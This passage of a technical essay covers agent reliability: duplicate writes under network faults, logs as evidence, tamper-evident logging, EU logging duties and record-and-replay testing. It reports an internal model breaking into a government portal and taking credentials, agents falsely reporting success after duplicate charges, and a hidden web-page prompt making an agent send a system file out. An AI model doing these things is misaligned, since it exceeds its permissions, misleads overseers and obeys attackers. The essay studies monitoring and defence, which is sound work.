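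Li proves that if the agent resends a request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, the request takes effect exactly once under all five outcomes. The service must carry out each key at most once, return the original outcome for repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. Since every copy of the request carries the same key, at most one can have an effect, and the acknowledgement confirms that at least one did. The first attempt must include the key, because when the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees no error and has no reason to add one later.

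Real services may not meet these conditions fully:

- **The key can expire.** Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours, and reusing one after its removal can make a second charge. The longest delay between two attempts therefore has to fit inside the key's lifetime, and *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) observes that developers get this advice but nothing checks whether they follow it.
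- **The service may check the key too early.** Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulates a service that looks for a completed write with the same key when a request arrives, but doesn't reserve the key. A retry can then get in while the original is pending, and both go through.
- **The key may identify the wrong thing.** *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a key based only on the user can merge two legitimate operations into one. A fresh key for every attempt has the opposite fault, since the service will treat each retry as new work.

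*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a standard way to send idempotency keys in an HTTP header. It was still a draft in October 2026, and it lets each service decide when keys expire. Under the draft, a service should return a conflict error if a retry arrives while it is still processing the original request. Stripe also does this, and warns that an agent that responds to the error by generating a new key can start a second operation.

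An idempotency key also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn what happened. If a charge returns error 500, Stripe stores that error and returns it for every retry with the same key. The agent can't get an acknowledgement by retrying with that key, so it has to look up the payment instead.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured this difference by crashing an agent's software around the moment of a write. In 200 pairs of crashed or repeated writes, the full system, which combined keys with a lasting record of each action and a check of the target after a crash, caused no duplicates. Three simpler versions each caused 117. When Xu removed only the check, the system still caused no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the write, it could not establish whether the write had happened. Xu tested one system on a single machine, using a database built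 for the study, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

### How agents handle hidden outcomes

Li built LIMBO, a test environment that simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. It can inject twelve kinds of fault, some ambiguous, such as a late write, and some clear, such as a service that is down. LIMBO grades each run against an effect ledger. Li ran nine models with a minimal harness and some of them also with production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI), for a total of 25,930 runs.

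The table gives the share of runs with the minimal harness that had a duplicate. Every task included an instruction to do each action exactly once.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Error 500, though the write went through | 8% | 47% |
| Request still in flight | 56% | About 70% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

(The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only part of the tests, so Li left it out of the combined figures.)

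The frontier models did well on lost acknowledgements because they nearly always read the records before trying again. The same habit fails when the request is still being processed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 submitted a post to LinkedIn, got a timeout, listed the recent posts, didn't find it and published it again. The original went through 90 seconds after the agent had sent it.

Waiting didn't help, at least the way the agents did it. All 123 agents that waited a minute or more and then resent a late write caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose records lag, and they waited for the documented lag, counted from the error. They needed to count from when the original write went through, but they couldn't know when that was. Of the 84 runs in which the agent never resent the write, 99% had no duplicate or omission.

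Being able to read back a write could lead to more duplicates. Across the faults in which the original write took effect, frontier models that could read back trusted what they saw and duplicated 28–31% of writes. They duplicated only 13% when the service offered no way to read back, and in that case they usually asked the simulated human operator. This evidence is weaker than the other results because only one of the simulated platforms had no way to read back.

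Li also tested policies in which the harness waits before reading back. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds gave exactly-once success in 43% of runs, and waiting 120 seconds gave 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Having the harness automatically attach keys to every write gave 94% in a minute and a half.

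In LIMBO's standard setup, only billing and one social platform accept keys. When Li made every write accept one, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. Agents resent 432 late writes with the original key, and none of these caused a duplicate. The remaining late duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried.

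The agents' own reports would not have revealed most of this. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in the main experiment.

All the faults are simulated, so these rates measure what agents do after a particular fault, not how often they charge people twice in practice. That also depends on how often real services lose or delay requests. Li chose the delays, and a service whose requests never arrive more than a few seconds late would cause far fewer duplicates. Removing the instruction to act exactly once raised duplicates of late writes from 58% to 71% in matched runs.

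LIMBO builds on three other studies from 2026. One, Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?*, introduced pairs of runs with identical timeouts in which the write had succeeded in only one. According to Li, the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key, but Sun did not cover delayed visibility or partial writes. Another, Sanjana Gopnal Swamy's IdempotencyBench, compares retry methods using scripted agents instead of language models.

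Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested one model on two tasks with software that checks whether a write took effect before repeating it. They found fewer duplicates but acknowledge that some can still occur on services without keys. When Li added a version of this check, Claude Opus 5.5 had exactly-once success in 77% of runs with or without it. The lack of improvement is plausible for a model that already checks for itself.

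### Comparing two systems under faults

None of LIMBO's fault-free runs in the main experiment produced a duplicate, so a test suite without faults would show no difference in duplication between the models. Adding lost acknowledgements might not separate them either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had duplicate rates of 0% on faults that reading back could resolve, and 74% when the network delivered a request twice. But when the request was still in flight, GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of writes and Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated 68%.

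A change of harness can also go unnoticed until something fails. Many software libraries retry automatically after a timeout, before the model receives any error. Adding such retries in LIMBO cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, although they have no effect when every request succeeds. In another condition, the model received a message that the harness would check the records before repeating a write. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator for help less often, and its rate of duplicating late writes rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't detect requests in flight any better than the model could.

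The time of the snapshot matters as well. Suppose a request to charge Ana 40 euros times out because it is stuck in the network, and it reaches the payment service after 90 seconds. Three agents respond differently, and each finishes within a minute:

| What the agent does | Charges after 1 minute | Charges after 2 minutes | Charges after 2 minutes if the original was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the charge again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
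| Sends it again without a key | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Leaves it and reports that the outcome is unknown | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After one minute, both agents that resent the charge seem to have succeeded, and the cautious one seems to have failed. A minute later, Ana has paid twice if the agent resent the charge without a key, while the cautious agent has left the correct state. If the original charge was lost, retrying with a key and retrying without one will look the same however long we wait.

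LIMBO avoids taking snapshots too early by letting every pending request finish before it grades the run. With a real service, we would have to wait for the longest possible delay and then for the records to be updated. If the service doesn't state a maximum delay, we should include how long we waited in the result, such as "the same charges one hour after the run".

Both systems must also face the same faults. LIMBO attaches each fault to a specific write, such as the first charge to a particular customer, so the fault hits the same action even if one agent reads more records beforehand. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) instead gives every eligible step some probability of a fault. Its schedules are reproducible, but a system that takes more steps tends to encounter more faults.

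A fault attached to a particular action won't occur if the agent never takes that action. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two kinds of fault tied to a specific tool occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. Counting the other trials as successful recoveries can make an agent look robust when it only avoided the fault. LIMBO excludes such runs from its duplicate rates and reports separately how often each fault occurred.

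The comparison must also use the tool contracts that the systems will have in deployment. On LIMBO's standard services, GPT-5.6 Sol had duplicates in 35–37% of the relevant runs, depending on the harness. With keys available on every write, it had none in any of the four harnesses. If a company tests its agents on a simulated mail service with keys, the results therefore don't show how the agents will behave on a service without keys.

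Even the description of a contract can change the result. When Li removed the statements about delayed records from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in matched runs. Liu and colleagues kept the contract fixed and added one line to the prompt mentioning a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was described as an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly all 40 times with either wording, so a test that used only the first description would have found almost no difference between the three models.

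## Logs as evidence of what a system did

A company that runs an agent on real services has three sources of evidence about what the agent did: the agent's own report, the log, and whatever part of the environment the company can inspect. All three are weaker than an effect ledger like LIMBO's, which the company does not have.

The three can disagree, as they did when assistant B replied "Done", its log missed the first charge and the payment service had a record of both. Each source supports a different claim about two systems:

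| If these match | We can claim that both systems | They may still differ in |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' reports | Told the user the same thing | Everything they did |
| The logs | Made the same recorded calls | Calls that bypassed the log, and what the services did with the calls |
| The environments | Left the same state, in the parts we inspected | The route they took, and effects that arrive later |

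The agent's report is the weakest source, since the agents in LIMBO usually reported success even after a duplicate. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. A log of the call exposes this error without relying on the agent's report.

Reports can still include an agent's reasons for a call, which the call itself leaves out. In another of Vispute and Kadam's examples, two agents check the same database component at the same point in their runs. One is working through the infrastructure layer by layer, and the other is reacting to the letters "TNS" in an error message. Their calls are identical, but the second agent might skip the check if the message were worded differently. The agents' stated reasons could reveal this, although Vispute and Kadam warn that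 an agent may make up its reasons afterwards.

### An effect found eight weeks late

Even when a log records an effect, someone has to look for it. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved non-public data.

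OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began that review only after a separate July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

The email stated that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from the portal (quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). OpenAI may have missed them in its first reading of the records, or learned of them from another source. Either way, reporting no evidence in the log was a much weaker claim than saying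 the access did not happen.

In June, comparing this model's logs with another model's could have revealed the break-in, provided the comparison counted commands run on someone else's server as a difference. Comparing the models' answers would not have revealed it.

### What a log has to contain

We can compare two runs only on what both logs contain. Each gap below can lead to a wrong verdict about two billing assistants. (Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.)

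| Missing from the log | A false verdict that can follow |
|---|---|
| Model and harness versions | A new harness changed the agent's behaviour, when in fact the provider had updated the model |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Two assistants differ, when they are the same assistant run at different temperatures |
| Full arguments | Charges of 40 and 400 euros are the same |
| Full results | One assistant chose the wrong amount, when the invoice service had returned a different amount |
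| Order of calls | An assistant that emailed a customer before checking whether she had opted out matches one that checked first |
| Causal links between calls | A refund based on the wrong customer's record matches one based on the right record |
| Errors and retries | An assistant that sent a charge three times matches one that sent it once |
| State before each write | Two assistants that set an address to "Rome" made the same change, when one address was already Rome |
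| State after each write | Two updates had the same effect, when one service saved only part of the data |

Vispute and Kadam's record has separate version fields for the agent, the model and the prompt, which is sensible because a company can change any one of them alone.

Causal links are harder to record. If an agent looks up two customers in parallel and then makes two refunds, timestamps don't show which lookup led to which refund. The harness can list the results the model had received before each call, but the list doesn't show which results the model used.

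Storing the whole database before and after every write would take a lot of space. Storing only the rows the write was supposed to change takes less, but misses any other rows the service changed as a result.

Even a sparse log can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the final answer. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David ran a small calculator application 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. Its manager agent had instructions to delegate the arithmetic to other agents and not to call tools itself. The researchers reduced the logs to three columns (agent, tool and time), which still showed that the manager did arithmetic itself in most runs. Without the agent column, many of these runs would have looked the same as runs in which the manager delegated.

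The same three columns would not show a multiplication with the wrong numbers, because they leave out the arguments.

### Computing the state from the log

Event sourcing is a way of building software in which the log is the primary record. Instead of overwriting a customer's balance, a program adds an event to the log, such as "Ana paid 40 euros", and computes the balance from the events. This computation is a fold, which starts from an initial state s₀ and applies the events e₁ to eₙ one after another:

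sₖ = apply(sₖ₋₁, eₖ), for k = 1, …, n

If two systems start in the same state, use the same deterministic apply function and have equal logs, their computed states are equal at the end. This is because applying the same event to equal states produces equal states, so the two states stay equal after each event.

The *actual* states are equal only if every write passes through the log. Suppose Ana owes 40 euros, and each of two agents handles a copy of her account. The second agent also runs a script that edits the database directly:

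| Step | Owed in the first copy | Owed in the second copy | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 euros | 40 euros | Initial state |
| Ana pays 40 euros | 0 | 0 | Yes, in both |
| The agent adds an invoice for 25 euros | 25 euros | 25 euros | Yes, in both |
| A script deletes that invoice | 25 euros | 0 | No |

The logs are equal, and replaying either one shows that Ana owes 25 euros, but in the second copy she actually owes nothing. We can detect this by comparing the state computed from each log with a snapshot of the real state. A mismatch means that a write bypassed the log, an event is wrong, or the apply function is wrong.

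A log of tool calls doesn't necessarily record what happened, because a call is only a request. "Charge Ana 40 euros" may fail, or may succeed after the harness has recorded a timeout. "Charge Ana the amount due" is worse, because the amount depends on the state at the time. To reconstruct the state reliably by applying an agent's log entries in order, we need entries that record what changed, preferably written by the service that made the change.

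### What standard logs record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It stores each operation, such as one model call or one tool call, as a "span" with a list of attributes. Its conventions for generative AI still had the status "Development" in April 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets these requirement levels:

| Attribute | Model call | Tool call |
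|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | Required | Required |
| Provider of the model | Required | Not listed |
| Type of error | Required if the call fails | Required if the call fails |
| Name of the requested model | Required if available | Not listed |
| Random seed | Required if the request includes one | Not listed |
| Temperature and similar settings | Recommended | Not listed |
| Name of the tool | Not listed | Recommended |
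| Instructions and messages | Opt-in | Not listed |
| Arguments and results | Not listed | Opt-in |

By default, logs can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions without containing any arguments or results. They might show that both assistants called charge_card without an error, even if one charged 40 euros and the other 400. OpenTelemetry gives good reasons for this default, since the content is often sensitive and large. For production systems that need the content, the conventions suggest storing it elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting references in the spans. Anyone who plans to compare two systems has to turn on content recording before the runs, because they can't recover the arguments later from spans recorded without them.

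The conventions also change often. Greptime (2026), a vendor's blog, lists changes to the generative AI attributes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the provider attribute, and 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the span's name. Existing software should keep using the version of the conventions it already uses by default, so two systems may record the same call under different names. TinyFish, another vendor, points out that the conventions now cover the agent's version but not who authorised the agent to act. To judge whether a write was authorised, as SABench does, we would need a record of who authorised the agent from another source.

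### Recording from outside the agent

Spans come from the harness or from libraries inside it, so they don't record what happens elsewhere. A harness may log one successful "run script" call without logging that the script deleted a hundred files.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's activity at the level of the operating system. It uses eBPF, which lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The tool reads the agent's messages to and from the model in the encryption library, where they are unencrypted. It also records kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server, and follows every program that the agent's programs start.

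In one test, an agent followed the instructions for building a piece of software to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the first visit to the page to the transfer of the file, and merged them into 37.

AgentSight added 3.4% to the running time when an agent studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled the repository, an average of 2.9%. But Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without it. The code-writing task took about 23 seconds, so 4.9% is roughly one second, and variation between the agent's runs could easily account for some of that.

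Zheng and colleagues argue that kernel monitoring captures every system action, even in programs that the agent starts. This applies only to the monitored machine, so their tool, AgentSight, can record a connection to a payment service but not whether the service charged the card. AgentSight also has to infer which model response led to which action, using the programs' ancestry, matching text and a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. If an agent schedules a job for the night, the job will start outside that window, and perhaps outside the agent's family of programs.

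Vispute and Kadam propose a lighter arrangement with three separate recorders. One logs every message between the agent and its Model Context Protocol servers, another logs shell commands before they run, and the third records changes to files. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them. A program then compares them with the agent's own record and computes a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which falls when the agent omits calls or invents them.

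If the shell starts a Python script that sends a network request, the recorders might log only the command that started the script. Vispute and Kadam describe the design in their paper but have not yet validated it across different workloads.

These gaps matter most when they affect one system more than the other. If the old assistant makes all its changes through logged tools and the new one uses scripts whose changes aren't logged, the new one will seem to make fewer changes. It is better to run both under the same outside recorder and report how much of each system's activity the recorder covered.

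### What tamper-evident logs guarantee

An agent that can write to its own log could delete an embarrassing entry, and so could an employee. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry eᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

H is a cryptographic hash function, so finding a second input with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Suppose a log contains a charge, a refund and a receipt, and an auditor keeps a copy of h₃. If someone later removes the refund, changes its amount or swaps two entries, recomputing the chain will no longer give h₃.

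The guarantee depends on the auditor's outside copy of the fingerprints. Without it, someone who controls the log can change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint. Entries added after the auditor's last copy are also unprotected, so an operator could delete them unless the auditor collects fingerprints often.

A hash chain protects entries only after the system has written them. If B's harness never logs the charge whose confirmation went missing, the chain will still be valid. If an agent writes "searched Montreal" after searching Ashburn, the chain preserves the false entry. Two intact logs that match therefore show that the recorded histories are the same and that nobody has edited them since. To find omissions, we need an independent record of the effects, such as the payment service's.

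### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, education and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must technically allow events to be recorded automatically over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and monitoring the system in operation.

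Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, according to the appliedAI Institute.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as their start date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

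| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products that EU safety law regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The three purposes don't determine whether a log must contain full arguments or the state before and after each write. A provider could therefore keep logs that are detailed enough to monitor risks but not to compare two systems. The six-month minimum may also be too short. A company that replaces a hiring assistant in January and discovers a problem in September may find that it has already deleted the logs showing how the old assistant, the reference system, behaved.

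## Replaying recorded runs with a changed system

If a log contains the full arguments and results of every tool call, we can also use it to test a new system. We give the new billing assistant the request the old one received and answer each of its tool calls with the result from the old run. Both assistants then get the same customer and invoice data, and the payment service doesn't receive a second charge.

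### Recording a run and serving it back

Engineers call this method record and replay. It has four steps:

1. During the original run, a program between the agent and the outside world intercepts every call.
2. It passes each call on and stores the request together with the response.
3. Later, we start the new version on the same task, without access to the network.
4. When the new version makes a request, the program looks for a matching request in the recording and returns the stored response.

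*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that records and replays agent runs using a proxy, a program that the agent's web traffic passes through. The proxy intercepts calls to the model's provider and to the tools, so agrepl stores both. Taiwrash describes replay in the tool's code repository, *agrepl*, as "a lookup, not a re-execution". The agent's own code runs again, but every response from outside comes from the recording.

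What we can test depends on which answers we serve from the recording:

| From the recording | Running again | What we can test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tool responses | The harness | A new harness |
| Tool responses only | The harness and the model | A new model or new instructions |
| Model responses only | The harness and the tools | New versions of the tools |

In the last case, replaying a recorded decision to charge Ana's card would charge it again, so the tools need a safe place to run. A small replay package on PyPI, the Python package index, avoids this by never running tools during replay, so replaying a refund does not issue another one.

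The program also needs a rule for deciding which requests match. In agrepl, this is a request-key function, K(s). *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes another system, which identifies a tool response by the tool's name and a hash of its arguments, and a model response by a hash of the whole request, including the instructions and tool definitions. If we change one word of the instructions, no stored model response will match.

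Replays can fail if matching is too strict. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) explains that cagent, Docker's agent software, normalises the random identifiers OpenAI generates for tool calls because they would otherwise break every replay. Docker also advises making a new recording when an agent's instructions change significantly.

Matching can also be too loose. According to Tessl, the Python library VCR.py compares a request's method and address by default but ignores its headers and body. If a payment service takes the amount in the body, a new assistant that tries to charge 400 euros could get the confirmation recorded when the old one charged 40.

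Identical requests can need different answers. An assistant that checks a payment twice might first see "pending" and then "paid". *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore checks a request's position in the run as well as its content. If an assistant charged Ana twice, a replay without this check could return payment number 5f2 both times, as if the service had recognised a repeated idempotency key.

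### What perfect replay fidelity shows

Mudasiru proves a "determinism invariant" for agrepl and reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 in 250 replays across five workloads. Replay also cut the median time per step by 98.3%.

The usual argument for determinism is an induction. The same code with the same starting input makes the same first request. It gets the stored response, so it makes the same second request, and so on. *Repair or Resample?* lists what such a guarantee requires:

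- The task, starting state, code and settings are fixed.
- The agent's software always does the same thing when given the same state, input and response.
- The recording contains every outside response and scheduling decision that affects the state.
- The replay checks position and content before it returns a stored response.

When we replay a run with a changed system, we deliberately break the first condition. The induction then holds only as long as the new system makes the same requests as the old one.

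Perfect fidelity therefore shows that agrepl captured what these programs needed and served it back correctly. That is useful for reproducing bugs. It doesn't show that the model would make the same choices again, because the model's responses also come from the recording. 250 replays of five workloads are also much weaker evidence about other agents than 250 different workloads would be.

Perfect fidelity also does not show that the recording is still accurate. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes replay fidelity as internal consistency, which does not measure whether the outside world has changed since the recording. For example, Ana may have paid her invoice.

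When two runs differ, agrepl sorts differences in the headers of web requests and responses into signal and noise. Content delivery networks, which relay web traffic, add headers that vary from run to run and would otherwise hide the differences that matter. Any such sorting can go wrong in the same way as the placeholders we used for traces. For example, an idempotency key in a header may look like random noise, but if it changes between two attempts at the same charge, the customer may pay twice.

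Replaying a recording can also remove delays that affected the system's behaviour. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) replayed stored web pages and counted how often scripts on each site called certain browser functions. Only 54% of the counts matched the original visits, partly because stored responses arrive without network delay. An agent that retries a charge after thirty seconds without an answer will never retry in a replay where every answer arrives immediately.

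### Comparing calls up to the first divergence

Docker's replay package compares two recorded runs. Its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *replay* (2026), explains that the package ignores the model's text, because two runs almost always differ in wording even when they do the same work. It compares tool names and arguments turn by turn, including the turns of any sub-agents, and stops at the first divergence. It then reports how many turns matched and which of three things happened: the runs made different calls, the second run continued for longer, or the second run stopped earlier. (The documentation warns that the latest version of the software no longer includes this package.)

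The package stops at the first divergence because everything after it may be a consequence of it. This makes sense for finding out why a task that worked yesterday fails today, but it can hide the important difference when the goal is to show equivalence. If the new assistant makes one harmless extra read and later charges Ana twice, the package reports only the read. The comparison also leaves out tool results, so two runs count as identical if they made the same calls, even if one charge succeeded and the other failed.

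Vispute and Kadam propose "mock replay", in which a new model or prompt receives the tool results recorded in an old run. Their example is an agent that investigates why customers can't connect to a database. After each step, a program compares what the old and new models concluded from the same result, and at the end it compares their diagnoses. A company could do this with 50 past incidents before upgrading its model, without touching the live systems. Vispute and Kadam have planned an evaluation but not yet reported results.

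Mock replay suits an investigator whose work consists mostly of reads, but it also depends on the new model asking for the same things. Suppose the old billing assistant made four calls: it looked up Ana, opened invoice 1207, charged 40 euros and sent a receipt. The new assistant makes the same first two calls, then asks for all payments on the invoice, to check whether someone has already paid. The recording has no answer to this. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a replay needs an explicit rule for such calls, and each possible rule has a cost:

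| What the replay does | What the new assistant might do | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Nothing more | We never learn whether it would charge once, twice or not at all |
| Returns an error | Refuse to charge Ana | We are now testing how it handles an outage |
| Returns an empty list | Charge 40 euros | The list is a guess, and Ana may already have paid |
| Asks the live service | Find a payment and not charge | The payment is the one the old assistant made in the recorded run |

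Stopping is the safest rule, and the tool on PyPI uses it. But the two calls that matched were both reads. The charge and the receipt, which matter most to Ana, remain untested, even though the only known difference is that the new assistant was more careful.

Forcing the new system to follow the recording doesn't solve this. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) replays coding and security tasks by reusing tool outputs and enforcing which tool the agent selects. The similarity between the original and replayed sequences of calls was 0.92–0.94, compared with 0.68–0.70 when the same agents ran again without replay. This is a sensible way to put a realistic load on a server, which was the purpose, but it can't show which tool the agent would have chosen.

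The lower figures also show that an agent can diverge from its own recording, so one divergence doesn't prove that the new system is different. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that the outputs of hosted models vary even at temperature 0, partly because providers process requests in batches of different sizes. It therefore reports how often the actions match instead of claiming that runs are reproducible.

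We can get more comparisons from a recording by restarting the new assistant at every step of the old run, showing it everything the old assistant had seen and done so far, and recording only its next call. The billing run then gives four comparisons, even if the assistants make different third calls. This estimates how often the two assistants take different next steps from the same position, but only for positions the old assistant reached. It doesn't test how the new assistant handles the results of its own choices.

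### Environments that can answer new calls

To test what happens after the first divergence, we need something that can answer calls nobody recorded. There are four main options:

| Method | What answers a new read | What happens to a write |
|---|---|---|
| Resettable copy | Service software with test data | It changes the copy |
| Simulated tools with state | A language model that follows the tool's description | It changes a written summary of the state |
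| Proxy state evaluation | A language model that follows the facts of a scenario | It changes a state that another model infers |
| Shadow running | The live service | We have to block or simulate it |

A resettable copy is the most reliable of these if it runs the same software as the live service, but building one from scratch takes a lot of work. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) cites AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps that took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build.

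Starting two runs from the same data also doesn't always make them comparable. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the unchanged code from 71 failed AppWorld runs in fresh copies of the environment. Only 42 of the runs reproduced the original printed output, database changes and test verdict. The number rose to 68 when they also reset the random number generator before every step. Most of this difference came from text about when login tokens expire. If we compare only database changes and test verdicts, 66 runs match without the reset and 70 match with it.

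Copies that pass all these checks can still respond differently to the next call, which is more worrying when comparing two agents. In one case, the agent had logged in 20 times. One copy had issued a different login token each time, while the other had issued the same token every time. Liu and Lu then ran a program that logged out of the current session and tried to use the first token. The first copy accepted the token and gained a new playlist, but the second rejected it because logging out had cancelled its only token. If two billing assistants had run in those copies, we might have blamed the assistants for the difference.

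If a service keeps state between runs, a late write from one run may arrive during the next and cause a similar problem. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) studies this by keeping the tool calls fixed and varying whether runs share state, have their own copy or start from a reset.

### Simulated and inferred state

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates tools from their descriptions. It first checks each call with fixed rules and a language model. If the call is valid, the model writes a plausible response and updates a short summary of the state. For example, if the summary lists three apples in the cart and the agent removes one, the model changes the count to two. Later responses have to agree with the summary. Zhang and colleagues built Gecko so that agents could practise a task before using real tools, but it could also answer the new billing assistant's question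 about payments.

Gecko's checks accepted all correct arguments and caught all errors of form, such as text where the tool needs a number. Depending on the model, they caught only 63–71% of errors of meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a stock price tool expects the ticker AAPL. An agent that makes an error the checks miss could therefore succeed in the simulation and fail with the real tool.

There is no correct answer to compare a simulated response with, so Zhang and colleagues measured its quality indirectly, by having a language model judge whether runs had succeeded. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools, a drop of about five percentage points. It recognised 87.5% of the failed runs in both cases, so even with real tools it passed one failed run in eight.

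Proxy state evaluation, which Chuang and colleagues developed at PayPal, also replaces the database with language models. Someone writes a scenario containing the user's goal, the initial facts and the expected final state. One model plays the user and another simulates the tools. After each tool call, a third model reads the whole run so far and infers what the database would contain. Because it rereads the run each time, an early mistake need not carry over into every later state.

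Three people checked 50 of these inferred states and judged 92% of them correct, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The simulated tools returned unsupported information in 1.33% of runs, or 3.61% when a weaker model tracked the state. This error rate also rose as Chuang and colleagues removed facts from the scenarios. That matters when one assistant replaces another, because the new one may request information that the scenario's author didn't think to include.

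On whether the agent had achieved its goal, two human experts and the model that judged the runs all agreed in 82.7% of cases. (Chuang and colleagues give the sample as 50 conversations, but no whole number out of 50 makes 82.7%, so they must have calculated it in some other way.)

The choice of simulator can also change whether two agents look equivalent. With OpenAI models in all the supporting roles, Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved its goal in 76.1% of runs and a specially trained Qwen model in 77.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in those roles, the scores were 70.6% and 80.0%. Chuang and colleagues emphasise that their main conclusions held after this change, which is enough for ranking models. But a gap that grows from 1.2 to 9.4 percentage points is a serious problem for a claim of equivalence.

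### Running the new system in the shadow of the old one

In shadow running, the old system keeps serving customers while the new one receives a copy of each request. Customers never see the new system's answers. The test uses real requests, and the new system can make reads that the old one never made, because the live service will answer them.

*FIRE* (2026) describes a similar method for testing changes to large online services. The platform records between one in 14,800 and one in 100,000 requests and sends each one to both the old and the new version, in random order. It uses requests from the past one to four hours so that they don't refer to very old data. But the platform doesn't preserve whole user sessions, and two versions that receive the same requests are still not independent.

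Writes are the main difficulty. If both assistants can charge cards, Ana pays twice. If we block the new assistant's charge, we have to send it some response, and if we invent a confirmation, we are back to simulating. The invented confirmation also won't match the real payment records. If the new assistant checks them, it will find the old assistant's payment of 40 euros under a different number, and it might conclude that Ana has paid twice and try to refund her.

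Even reads aren't entirely safe. They add load to the service, and some services log them. Timing also matters, because the new assistant may open the invoice after the old one has charged for it.

Conversations are also a problem because the customer is replying to the old assistant. If the new one asks which of two invoices Ana means, nobody will answer. Shadow running is therefore most useful for comparing what two assistants look up and the first write each attempts. To see what they do after that write, we can continue the run in a resettable copy.

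### From the test to live use

Agreement in a test environment carries over to live use only if the environment responds as the live services would. We can partly check this by sending the old system's logged calls to the test environment, in order and from the same starting state, and comparing the responses with the real ones. This covers only the calls the old system made, so we should also try any read calls that only the new system makes on the live services, where that is safe.

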